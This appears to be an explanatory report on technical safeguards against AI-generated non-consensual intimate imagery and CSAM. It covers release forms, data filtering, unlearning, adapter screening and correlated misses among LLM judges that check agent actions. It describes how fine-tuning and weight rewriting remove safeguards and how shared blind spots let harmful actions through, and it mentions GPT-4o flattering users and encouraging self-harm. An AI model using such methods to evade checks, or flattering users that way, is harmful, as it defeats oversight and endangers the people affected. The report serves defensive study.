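Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, roughly ten times as many. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had worked separately, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. Four students made the same mistake of comparing angles by their cosines, which is mathematically valid but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working independently make the same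 mistakes on them.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions may help less than the theory predicts, not that they are useless, and they tested one fairly small program. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating what the experiment had done. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again trying out many versions of the same program, because language models have made them easy to write.

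AI filters can miss the same cases. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test set included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. The fixed patterns missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of the two judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

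The blind spot formula fits the judges' results quite well. The two judges' figures imply a shared blind spot of about 4.8%, with each judge missing about 6% of everything else. The formula therefore predicts that adding a third judge from the same company would reduce joint misses from 29 to about 27. Yang counted 26, whereas only one would be expected if the judges' misses were independent. Two of the three judges each missed fewer cases than the fixed patterns did, but the patterns caught 22 of the 26 cases that all three judges missed.

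Using judges from different companies helped less than one might expect. A fourth judge, from another company, caught 21 of the 26, but eight of those were referrals to a human reviewer, which count only if the deployment has one. Another judge, from a third company, shared about as many misses with the others as judges from the same company shared with each other.

The fixed patterns missed 53% of the harmful actions in a part of the collection they were not written for, even though nobody in the test was trying to evade them. Yang found no detectable link between the patterns' failures and the judges', but had too little data to show that the failures were independent. This is generally hard to show when failure rates are low, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence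 for software that must almost never fail. A generator doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, but if a stack missed only 0.1% of harmful cases, a test with 560 of them would probably find no misses.

Testing safeguards separately is even less reliable when the attacker adapts. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran adaptive attacks on six of their safeguards, leaving out the strongest. Based on the results for each safeguard alone, 47% of attacks should have succeeded against all six together, but 57% did. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five cut the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points expected from the separate tests.

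For NCII, the most important blind spot is consent. Neither a prompt filter, which examines words, nor an image classifier, which examines the picture, can usually detect consent, and a third classifier would have the same problem. The app's makers could instead refuse all sexual images of realistic people. They would then not need to judge consent, but they would also refuse some requests from people who want pictures of themselves or of someone who doesn't exist.

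### Where the comparison with social media fails

Social networks can rely heavily on matching pictures against the hashes of known abusive ones. An image generator makes a new picture each time, so its output usually isn't in any hash database. Matching can still catch known abusive pictures that people upload for editing, and later copies of generated pictures that someone has reported.

Networks also get help from their users. Grimmelmann points out that companies like user moderation because people are more responsive than software and the work falls on the users. When a generator makes a picture, only the person who asked for it sees it at first, and that person is unlikely to report it. The host has to detect the abuse itself or wait until the picture appears somewhere else.

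Stopping something early also has different benefits for misinformation and for generated pictures. In the Twitter simulations, a 10% reduction in individual sharing lowered the total by 26%, because preventing a post also prevented the replies and reposts that would have followed. Refusing to generate a picture prevents that picture and any copies of it, but the user can ask for another. A 53% reduction would be a good result for misinformation, but it does little for someone whose picture is in the other 47%.

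Removing the tool is the closest equivalent to stopping a story early. If a host takes down an adapter that reproduces a particular person's face, it prevents the pictures that later visitors would have made with it. Delay matters here too, because everyone who downloaded the adapter before it was removed still has a working copy.

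## How the form of release decides which stage can enforce

A whole model is as hard to take back as an adapter once people have downloaded it. But developers have options between publishing the weights and keeping the model entirely to themselves.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven, with a separate level for services that let customers retrain a model without downloading it.

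### Five forms of release

Larkspur's developer could offer the model in its own app, or sell access through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the developer's servers. It could let a cloud company, which rents out computing power, run the model and resell access, which is close to Larkspur's current arrangement. It could license the model to a phone maker to build into a phone, where it would work without an internet connection. Or it could publish the weights.

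Any safeguards trained into the weights come with the model in all five cases. The other checks differ.

| Form of release | Checks outside the weights | Who can switch them off | Who sees the requests | Can the developer repair a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Prompt, output and account checks | Developer | Developer | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Programming interface | The developer's checks, plus any the deployer adds | Developer; deployer for the optional ones | Developer and deployer | Yes, for everyone at once |
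| Resale through a cloud company | The cloud company's checks, sometimes with the developer's | Cloud company; deployer for the adjustable ones | Cloud company and deployer | Yes, once the cloud company installs the new version |
| Built into a device | Filters in the device's software | Device maker; owners who break its protections | Only the owner, if the model runs offline | Only on devices that install the update |
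| Open weights | Any filter the developer includes | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Only in copies whose holders adopt the fix |

When a model is offered through a programming interface, the developer deals with the deployer's account and may know nothing about the deployer's users. If one user of the photo app makes NCII, Larkspur's developer can warn the app's makers or cut off their access, but only the makers can close that user's account.

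Some checks are also optional for the deployer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls that work while a model is running, reports that OpenAI offers a free classifier that deployers can call before or after the model runs. Users of an app that calls the classifier cannot avoid it, but the app's makers can choose not to call it.

A cloud company that hosts a model can add its own safeguards. Google's cloud service lets customers adjust its filters for four kinds of content, including sexual material, but not its filter for CSAM. It also checks the images that customers send to Anthropic's models on its servers, separately from Anthropic's filtering.

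A company that sees requests may not keep them. OpenAI stores its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and customers can apply to have it keep no content. This protects privacy but makes it harder to notice someone who rewords the same refused request over several weeks.

A model built into a phone falls between hosted models and open-weight models. The phone's owner has the weights, but inside software that the phone maker controls. The phone could count refused prompts and lock the feature after ten, although the maker would never learn what the prompts were. Ansari did not rate this form of release separately and treated models that run on people's own machines as a gap in coverage.

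### Why control passes with the weights

The last row of the table follows from a general argument that whoever holds a model's weights controls the later checks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, support each of its four premises:

1. Filters are separate programs that run alongside the weights, so whoever runs the model can leave them out.
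2. The holder can change the weights. Further training can remove a model's refusals or give it abilities it lacked. Enough of it will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the work laborious.
3. The developer does not see the requests. It cannot notice a pattern of abuse, and it has no account to close.
4. Nobody can recall the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

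If these premises are true, people who hold a model's weights can choose how far to follow the developer's rules. The researcher Toby Shevlane called the alternative structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this as offering a model through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and withdraw access.

The argument applies to whoever runs the model, who may not be the person using it. A website that runs open weights for its visitors can filter every prompt, and the visitors cannot turn the filter off. Publishing the weights therefore moves the enforcement point from the developer to anyone who runs the model for others. That enforcement point disappears only when people run the model for themselves or the website's owner has no interest in stopping abuse. In either case, social networks can still remove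 the resulting pictures, because they don't need the weights to do that.

Some models are also harder to change than others. Filtering sexual images out of the training data makes a generator harder to retrain for abuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest models need so much computing power that mainly well-resourced groups can retrain or even run them. This protects large text models more than it protects the subjects of NCII, because people already run image generators on their own computers. Even for text models the protection is limited, because one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

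Tse and colleagues therefore recommend assessing an open model by what a well-resourced team could get it to do after retraining, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted model.

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so it makes sense to start with a hosted model and widen access in steps. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, did this with its model GLM-5.3. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests another intermediate step for the most capable models, in which only credentialed researchers can download the weights, as with some medical databases. This limits the weights to people who have agreed to conditions, but a single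 leak would make the weights public.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.0

Two image generators released four months apart in 2022 show the difference in practice. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and kept the weights on its own servers. Kamachee and colleagues list the safeguards it reported:

- It filtered sexual images out of the training data.
- It tested the model internally and had outsiders red-team it.
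- It blocked prompts that contained explicit content or the names of celebrities.
- It filtered the finished pictures.
- It required users to register with a verified email address and state what they intended to do.
- It suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system as problems appeared.

Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make NCII of particular people.

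Stable Diffusion 1.0 followed in August as open weights, with the unenforceable terms and removable classifier described earlier. Stability AI had also run a beta test, but it did not report any red teaming for NCII. The training data came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that included pornography and, as researchers later found, CSAM.

At first, people who misused the model mostly made pictures of celebrities. In September 2022, researchers published a technique for teaching an image generator what a particular person looks like from three to five photographs. Nobody outside OpenAI could apply it to DALL-E 2, because it works by retraining the model. Anyone with the skill could apply it to Stable Diffusion, and simple interfaces soon made the skill unnecessary. Dozens of apps for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) appeared. The research company Graphika found that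 34 providers of such services had over 24 million visitors in September 2023, though this figure doesn't show which model each provider used.

The two models differed in their training data as well as their form of release, since OpenAI had filtered its data and Stability AI had not. Stability AI's next major version was also open but had filtered data, and people used it far less for sexual content. The evidence is also uneven, because researchers can search public websites for versions of an open model but cannot inspect OpenAI's logs. The form of release did clearly determine whether the safeguards could stay in place. OpenAI could keep its filters on and improve them, but users could remove Stability AI's.

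### Twenty mechanisms and whom they stop

The twenty mechanisms in Ansari's survey, like DALL-E 2's filters, work while the model is running. Six monitor use, for example by counting each customer's requests. Seven verify what happened, for example by signing a record of an agent's tool calls so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The other seven enforce rules and include output filters, rate limits and the power to shut off a customer's access.

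Ansari rated how close each of the twenty mechanisms is to being usable, based mainly on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. Two should be ready in roughly two to three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is only an idea. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. On a statistical measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.74 or 0.53, depending on how much a near miss counts.

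These ratings record that a technology exists. A provider's documentation can show that the provider sells an output filter, but not how many harmful pictures the filter catches.

Ansari then asked whom each mechanism would stop. The table gives the number of mechanisms, out of twenty, that rate as adequate.

| Resources of the adversary | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
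| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 0 |

The mechanisms work best against ordinary users because providers designed many of them with those users in mind. A deployer with enough resources can run models on its own machines and so avoid a provider's filters, identity checks and location restrictions. Seventeen of the twenty mechanisms rate as inadequate against a state acting as a deployer. The other three give partial protection: rate limits, signed records of tool calls, and secure areas of a chip that can prove which model ran there.

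The top row is probably too optimistic for image generators. Ansari's ratings are for commercial services, where a deployer with few resources has to rely on a provider. Someone who wants to start an app for making NCII can avoid the provider by downloading an open image model, even with far fewer resources than a state.

Mechanisms are also less effective against a fine-tuner, someone who retrains the model. Output filtering is rated inadequate against fine-tuners with medium or high resources. Permission rules for agents, sandboxes (sealed environments that limit what an agent's actions can affect) and off-switches partly work against fine-tuners with medium resources but fail against those with high resources. Publishing safety test results is rated adequate at every resource level, since a test could reveal that a model has changed. Ansari calls this rating doubtful because a fine-tuner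 could skip the test or submit a different model.

The enforcement ratings are deliberately strict because each one covers a whole mechanism. Retraining removes only the safeguards in the weights. A separate classifier on the provider's servers still examines every output, and the provider can still suspend the account. If Larkspur's developer offered retraining as a service, a customer could weaken the model's own refusals but would still face the output check. A customer who retrained a downloaded copy could remove the refusals and would also avoid the output check.

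### Two bottlenecks in the supply chain

Kamachee and colleagues map how open-weight video models reach the people who misuse them. Tens of developers and distribution platforms, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, supply the models. Thousands of modifiers then retrain them or make adapters. The modified versions power hundreds of applications, which serve millions of users. Users with enough skill can skip the applications and download a model directly.

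Developers and distribution platforms are the bottlenecks, because there are few of them and nearly everything passes through them. If a developer filters its training data, every later version starts from the safer model. If a platform removes a file, nobody can get it there any more, whereas closing one application leaves hundreds of others. A government also has far fewer organisations to supervise at these two stages than at any later one.

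People who modify a model often upload their versions to the same platforms, where others modify them again. A platform can therefore check the model each time someone uploads a new version, whereas the developer could check it only once, before release.

Usage is also concentrated. Kamachee and colleagues counted AI videos on Civitai and found that a single family of open-weight models accounted for over 90% of the sexual videos and over 90% of the rest, so its share of the sexual videos mostly reflects its popularity on the site. The counts come from search results. They cover sexual content in general because searching for NCII would have raised legal and ethical problems.

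*Combatting deepfakes* (2024) describes a similar supply chain and includes compute providers, which rent out machines for training and running models, among the few organisations at its start. They could be a third bottleneck for applications with many visitors, which need a lot of computing power, but not for someone running a model on a home computer.

### Whether one careless release cancels everyone else's care

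Safeguards on one model can still prevent some NCII when another capable model is available without them, because many people who would misuse a tool in front of them won't spend a weekend looking for one. Kamachee and colleagues make this point in reply to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one unprotected model makes it pointless for anyone else to be careful. Friction, the effort it takes to find and use a tool, matters especially for NCII because many of the people who make it are teenagers with little technical skill.

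Their evidence comes from digital piracy. Pirated films are always available to someone determined enough, but one study found that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. Another found that people moved towards legal sources when search engines merely ranked piracy sites lower.

These studies are good evidence that small obstacles change what many people do, but weaker evidence of how much friction would reduce NCII. Someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate has no legitimate alternative and may keep looking. NCII also harms particular people, so someone whose picture is already circulating gains little from a fall in the total, whereas a film studio benefits from any fall in piracy.

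Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early decisions have lasting effects. LAION-5B came out in March 2022, researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use some of them. A careful release avoids passing problems like this on to later models, even if a careless release already exists.

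The main weakness of the friction argument is that one person can remove the friction for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people would make NCII if it took a minute, but only 50 would if it took a weekend of technical work. If one of those 50 puts the finished tool on a website, the other 950 can make it in a minute too. The developer's obstacle therefore lasts only while the modified versions and the applications built on them are hard to find, which depends mostly on the platforms.

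Hosting platforms can also make models harder to obtain, though people find ways around this. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users organised to copy more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal by hosting platforms a significant barrier to many casual users, but not to motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. A careless release therefore reduces the benefit of other companies' precautions but does not eliminate it.

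Developers sometimes rely on a milder version of the same argument when they assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what people can already do. If an equally capable open model exists, the marginal risk of releasing another may be small. Tse and colleagues recommend this comparison but warn that small increases can add up over many releases, even though each developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly riskier than the last one.

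### Closed models can fail too

A company that keeps its model's weights private can enforce its rules, but it still has to do so. People used xAI's Grok, a closed model, to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) on a large scale from late December 2025. A company can also weaken its own safeguards by letting customers retrain a hosted model. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used such services to override those safeguards, so the difference between hosted and open-weight models is less sharp.

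A closed model can also stop being closed if someone steals its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could remove the safeguards from a model that its developer had never prepared for open release. For example, the developer might have left sexual images in the training data and relied on an output filter to stop users from receiving similar ones.

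Closed release also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. Researchers who have the weights can look for flaws that are hard to find by sending requests, and can test how retraining changes the model. Kamachee and colleagues could count how often people on public websites used each open video model for sexual content, but for DALL-E 2 they had to rely on OpenAI's description of its safeguards and the absence of public evidence of abuse.

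## Safeguards inside the model's weights

Developers can build safeguards into the weights in three main ways. They can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove an ability the model already has. These are the only safeguards left when someone runs a downloaded model privately, and their value depends on how much work it takes to undo them.

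### What each safeguard changes

To train an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, the developer adds random noise to a captioned picture and has the model predict the noise. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment, usually based on a small batch of pictures, is called a step. Text models learn similarly, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter than the original, on examples chosen for a purpose.

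Filtering the training data determines how training adjusts the model's weights. If a model has never trained on sexual images, someone who wants it to generate them has to find suitable pictures and train the model on them.

Refusal training shows a text model harmful requests paired with refusals until a refusal becomes the likely answer. The model still has the knowledge it would need to comply, so fine-tuning on examples of compliance can make it comply again. An image generator can't refuse in words, so the closest equivalent is to train it to produce a harmless or useless image instead.

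In unlearning, a more ambitious approach, the developer trains the model to do badly on the harmful subject while it keeps practising harmless ones. Much of the harmful ability often survives. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. It also reports that several hundred steps or fewer of further fine-tuning consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind.

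### Two versions of Stable Diffusion

The best-known evidence for filtering image generators' training data comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI left pornography in the training data for version 1.x, but used an automatic filter to remove adult content for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai to compare how people used the two versions.

| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | Ratio |
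|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for explicit images | 179,345 or more | 128 | About 1,400 |
| Explicit models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Explicit models per harmless model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.45 |

The first row is the total number of hits for three search terms. One term reached the site's display limit of 100,000 hits, so the true figure for version 1.x is higher.

Much of the gap reflects the greater popularity of version 1.x. The last two rows imply that people made about 75,700 harmless models from version 1.x and 930 from version 2.x, a factor of about 81. Relative to harmless models, explicit models are only about two and a half times as common for version 1.x. The image search has no count of harmless images, but if those also differed by a factor of 81, a 17-fold gap in explicit images would remain.

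This correction may go too far, because filtering may be one reason why version 2.x was unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not generate sexual content. Another complained that it also handled celebrities and artists poorly. Version 2.x also had a new text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt, so the filter was not the only change. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites later research showing that version 2.x could still produce explicit images. Filtering probably made abuse harder, but by much less than the ratio of 1,400 suggests.

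### Wan 2.1 and what developers disclose

Wan 2.1, an open-weight video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a less encouraging case. Its technical report says that Alibaba scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered it by those scores, but gives no further details. People nonetheless widely use the model to make explicit video.

The Wan 2.x family dominated Kamachee and colleagues' count of Civitai videos, both sexual and non-sexual, which mostly reflects its popularity. Their other counts are harder to explain by popularity. Among ten open-weight video models, Wan had 40% of the search hits in three sexual Reddit forums but 16% in three general ones. On Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models, Wan had 62% of the hits for explicit models and 41% of the hits for other models.

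Alibaba may have set its cut-off too loosely, or its classifier may have missed a lot. The filter may also have worked, and users may have trained the model to make explicit video afterwards, since Civitai hosts thousands of adapters for this. Alibaba has not published its cut-off or how much it removed, and it did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked. A host that reads "filtered" in a technical report therefore learns very little about what the model can do.

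Most developers disclose even less. Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports of the ten video models for five measures against NCII. The table shows how many of the ten covered each measure and at what length.

| Measure | No mention | Less than a paragraph | A paragraph or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Unlearning or other protective training | 9 | 0 | 1 |
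| Safety tests | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Release in stages | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NCII in the licence | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Licence terms come up most often. Only the maker of CogVideoX answered a request for more information. It confirmed that it had done some filtering and testing but did not say how much. Some other developers may have done more than they reported, and the search covered only reports in English.

### The limits of filtering pictures

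Image generators can combine things they learned separately, so to prevent CSAM, a developer has to remove either sexual content or depictions of children from the training data, as well as known abuse material. Thorn recommends keeping depictions of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and Creţu and colleagues tested how well that works.

In a comparison of more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures, the best caught 94% of the children but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In a collection of billions of pictures, a 6% miss rate leaves millions of children in the data.

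They then trained small image generators from scratch, with and without the filter. Testing with real abuse material would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They define the difficulty of getting a forbidden picture as the time it takes:

*T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q*

Here *t*₁ is the time needed to retrain the model, *t*₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and *Q* is the number of attempts needed to succeed with high probability. A user of a hosted model can usually only send prompts, so *t*₁ is zero and the developer has to make *Q* very large. Someone with the weights can spend time retraining the model to reduce *Q*.

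Filtering increased *Q*, but at most 12 prompts were still enough, although the children in the pictures looked at least six years older. A short fine-tuning run then brought *Q* back to roughly its level in the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning could reintroduce children even when the filter had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. Filtering also made the models worse at harmless subjects such as playgrounds.

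The same approach is even less practical for NCII involving adults, because a generator that cannot depict adults would be useless for most purposes. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed every picture of a person from the training data and could then no longer get it to produce people. Developers who want to prevent NCII therefore have to filter sexual content instead, as Stability AI did. The glasses experiment did not test this kind of filtering, and sexual content is harder to define than childhood.

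### Filtering what a text model knows

Text models provide a cleaner comparison, because O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same design on filtered and unfiltered data. Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter targeted biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions on related topics that are not dangerous in themselves.

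The filter had two stages. A word list first flagged documents that contained at least two listed terms, about 8% of the total. A classifier then processed only those documents to select which to remove, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and much worse on weapons-related questions. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. When the researchers only sent prompts, the two safeguards worked about equally well.

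The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. A business that adapted a model protected this way to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

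O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about the 10,000 steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material could be the bigger obstacle, since the benchmark and its related datasets cost over $200,000 to produce. Pornography is easy to find, so someone who wants to teach an image generator to make sexual pictures doesn't face that obstacle. The text models' resistance may therefore not carry over to image generators.

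Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models could answer the weapons-related questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might if the model could search the web. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text.

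Two studies from late 2026 follow up on these results. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) returned to the same models, using the fact that different sets of weights can give exactly the same outputs but learn at different speeds. After they rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, 293 steps of fine-tuning brought it to 69.3% on the training questions, compared with 68.9% for the original unfiltered model. It still did worse on new questions, at 54% against 60%. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights instead made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

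A model whose outputs reveal nothing can still learn quickly. Suppose, for example, that a model has one weight, *a*, and turns an input *x*, which is either 1 or −1, into *a* × *x*. If *a* is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about *x*. Someone then fine-tunes the model to output *x* itself. The error is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0, so a single gradient descent step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the output then always equals *x*.

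Rosati and colleagues call the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured an artefact of how the weights were written. Their own test was much shorter than 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show what would happen in a long attack. It does show that the number of steps an attack needs depends on its method, and that the absence of harmful information doesn't guarantee slow relearning. They add that filtering can still be useful.

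In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by using some of the removed documents, with medicine standing in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on removed medical documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model.

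| Method | Smallest model (113 million weights) | Largest model (about 1 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words | 0.16 million tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.17 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 0.39 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

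Suppression during training made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. It also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the closest harmless subject. The obstacle is still small in absolute terms, since the 2.09 million tokens needed for retraining are about one ten-thousandth of the text that model originally trained on. The rewriting that Rosati and colleagues used would be a useful test of this result too.

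### Unlearning in image generators

Developers who have already trained an image generator on sexual content can try unlearning instead of retraining from scratch. Older unlearning methods mostly fail when the model is later fine-tuned. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion from which one such method had erased Van Gogh's style, and the style returned within about 100 steps.

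Their own method alternates between two kinds of training step. One uses harmless pictures in the normal way, so that the model keeps its other abilities. The other uses examples of the unwanted subject and reduces this quantity:

*L* = −(prediction error) + β × (distance of internal signals from random noise)

The first term makes the model worse at depicting the unwanted subject, but a model can produce bad pictures while its internal signals still contain the information needed to make good ones. The second term therefore pushes those signals towards random noise, and β sets this term's weight.

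In the Van Gogh test, this blocked the style for about 600 training steps. After that, the model mostly copied its new training pictures and could not apply the style to other subjects. For sexual content, Kamachee and colleagues cite resistance up to 2,500 steps. An earlier method of the same type was also resistant but damaged harmless pictures much more.

The figure of 2,500 steps comes from a small test. Abdalla and colleagues used 40 explicit images, divided between the defence and the attack, and one model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Someone with more images or a different fine-tuning method might have more success. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps on models with a similar design in 16 minutes, so 2,500 steps don't take long. The method could stop someone who gives up after one failed attempt, but it would do little against someone willing to leave a computer running overnight.

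### Testing what a model could become

Prompts alone are a reasonable test of a hosted model that outsiders can't retrain, because users can only send it prompts. They are not enough for a model with open weights, which anyone can retrain. If O'Brien and colleagues had tested only with prompts, they would have rated filtering and circuit breaking about equal and missed that one of them fails after a little training on Wikipedia.

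A developer therefore has to attack a copy of its own model before release. It can fine-tune the copy on harmful examples, vary the method, and record how much training it takes to restore the ability. The work of Rosati and colleagues suggests that the attacks should include changes to the weights that take little compute, made before fine-tuning. The result shows only how hard the testers' best attack was, and an outsider may find a better one. None of the ten video developers reported any fine-tuning tests.

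For CSAM, developers in the United States cannot check the result by generating images, because producing such an image is illegal even as a test. Existing techniques for detecting whether a model was trained on abuse material have the same problem, according to *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), since they rely on prompting the model for it. Hosts also need to check the adapters that users upload. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that a check that doesn't generate outputs would spare investigators from producing and viewing harmful pictures.

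Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed such a check for adapters, which they call Gaussian probing. An image generator normally starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many small steps. The check uses the beginning of that process but never produces the picture:

1. The tester loads the adapter into the model it was made for.
2. The tester feeds in random noise without a prompt.
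3. At each step, a program records the signals in a few of the model's internal layers.
4. The program averages the signals over the steps, then repeats the process with new noise and averages again.
5. A classifier, trained on adapters whose purpose is already known, compares the result with the patterns typical of harmless, adult and abusive adapters.

For *m* samples of noise, the average is:

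Φ = (1/*m*) × (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₘ)

Each *H* is the averaged signal from one sample. Φ is a fingerprint of how the adapter changes the model's behaviour. The researchers used 512 samples for two of the three image generators they tested. Computing and security constraints limited them to four samples for the third, FLUX.1-dev. Authorised organisations kept the abusive adapters throughout, and the researchers never had any abuse material.

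The method caught every abusive adapter in the test: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for the later SDXL, and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. These numbers are small. If the adapters were a random sample, the true miss rate could still be about 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 4% for FLUX.1-dev.

The WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* reports 100% accuracy, but that figure covers only the abusive adapters. The method also wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless adapters for FLUX.1-dev and under 1% for the other two generators. A host that screened 100,000 harmless adapters at the higher rate would have about 4,200 false alarms to review. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that abusive and harmless adapters can be told apart, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

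They also tried a simple disguise that changes the size of the numbers in an adapter but not its purpose. A classifier applied directly to the weights got noticeably worse, while Gaussian probing held up. They did not test other disguises. They ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it privately first.

The check covers only individual adapters trained directly on harmful material, not several adapters used together, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a complete model. It may also miss adapters used to make NCII, because an adapter trained on ordinary portraits of one person may contain nothing sexual. Like filters on prompts and pictures, the check cannot detect consent.

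## Checks on prompts, outputs and accounts in hosted services

A hosted service can check prompts, outputs and accounts in addition to relying on safeguards in the model's weights. Users cannot remove these checks, but the checks still miss some misuse and hinder people who have done nothing wrong.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user of the photo app uploads a picture of herself on a beach and asks the app to remove the strangers behind her. The request is harmless, but several checks could wrongly flag it because it involves swimwear and a real person. A service with a full set of checks would handle the request in seven steps.

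| Step | What it has to work with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | The typed words | A short delay; wrongful blocks when harmless words look alarming |
| Upload check | The original photograph | A second model to run; wrongful blocks of ordinary beach or family pictures |
| The model's own refusal | The conversation so far | Little extra computing; refusals of permitted requests |
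| Output classifier | The finished picture | Computing already spent on a picture that nobody receives |
| Log | Every request from the account, and each check's decision | Storage and some loss of privacy |
| Later review | The context, and time to think about it | Staff; the user already has the picture |
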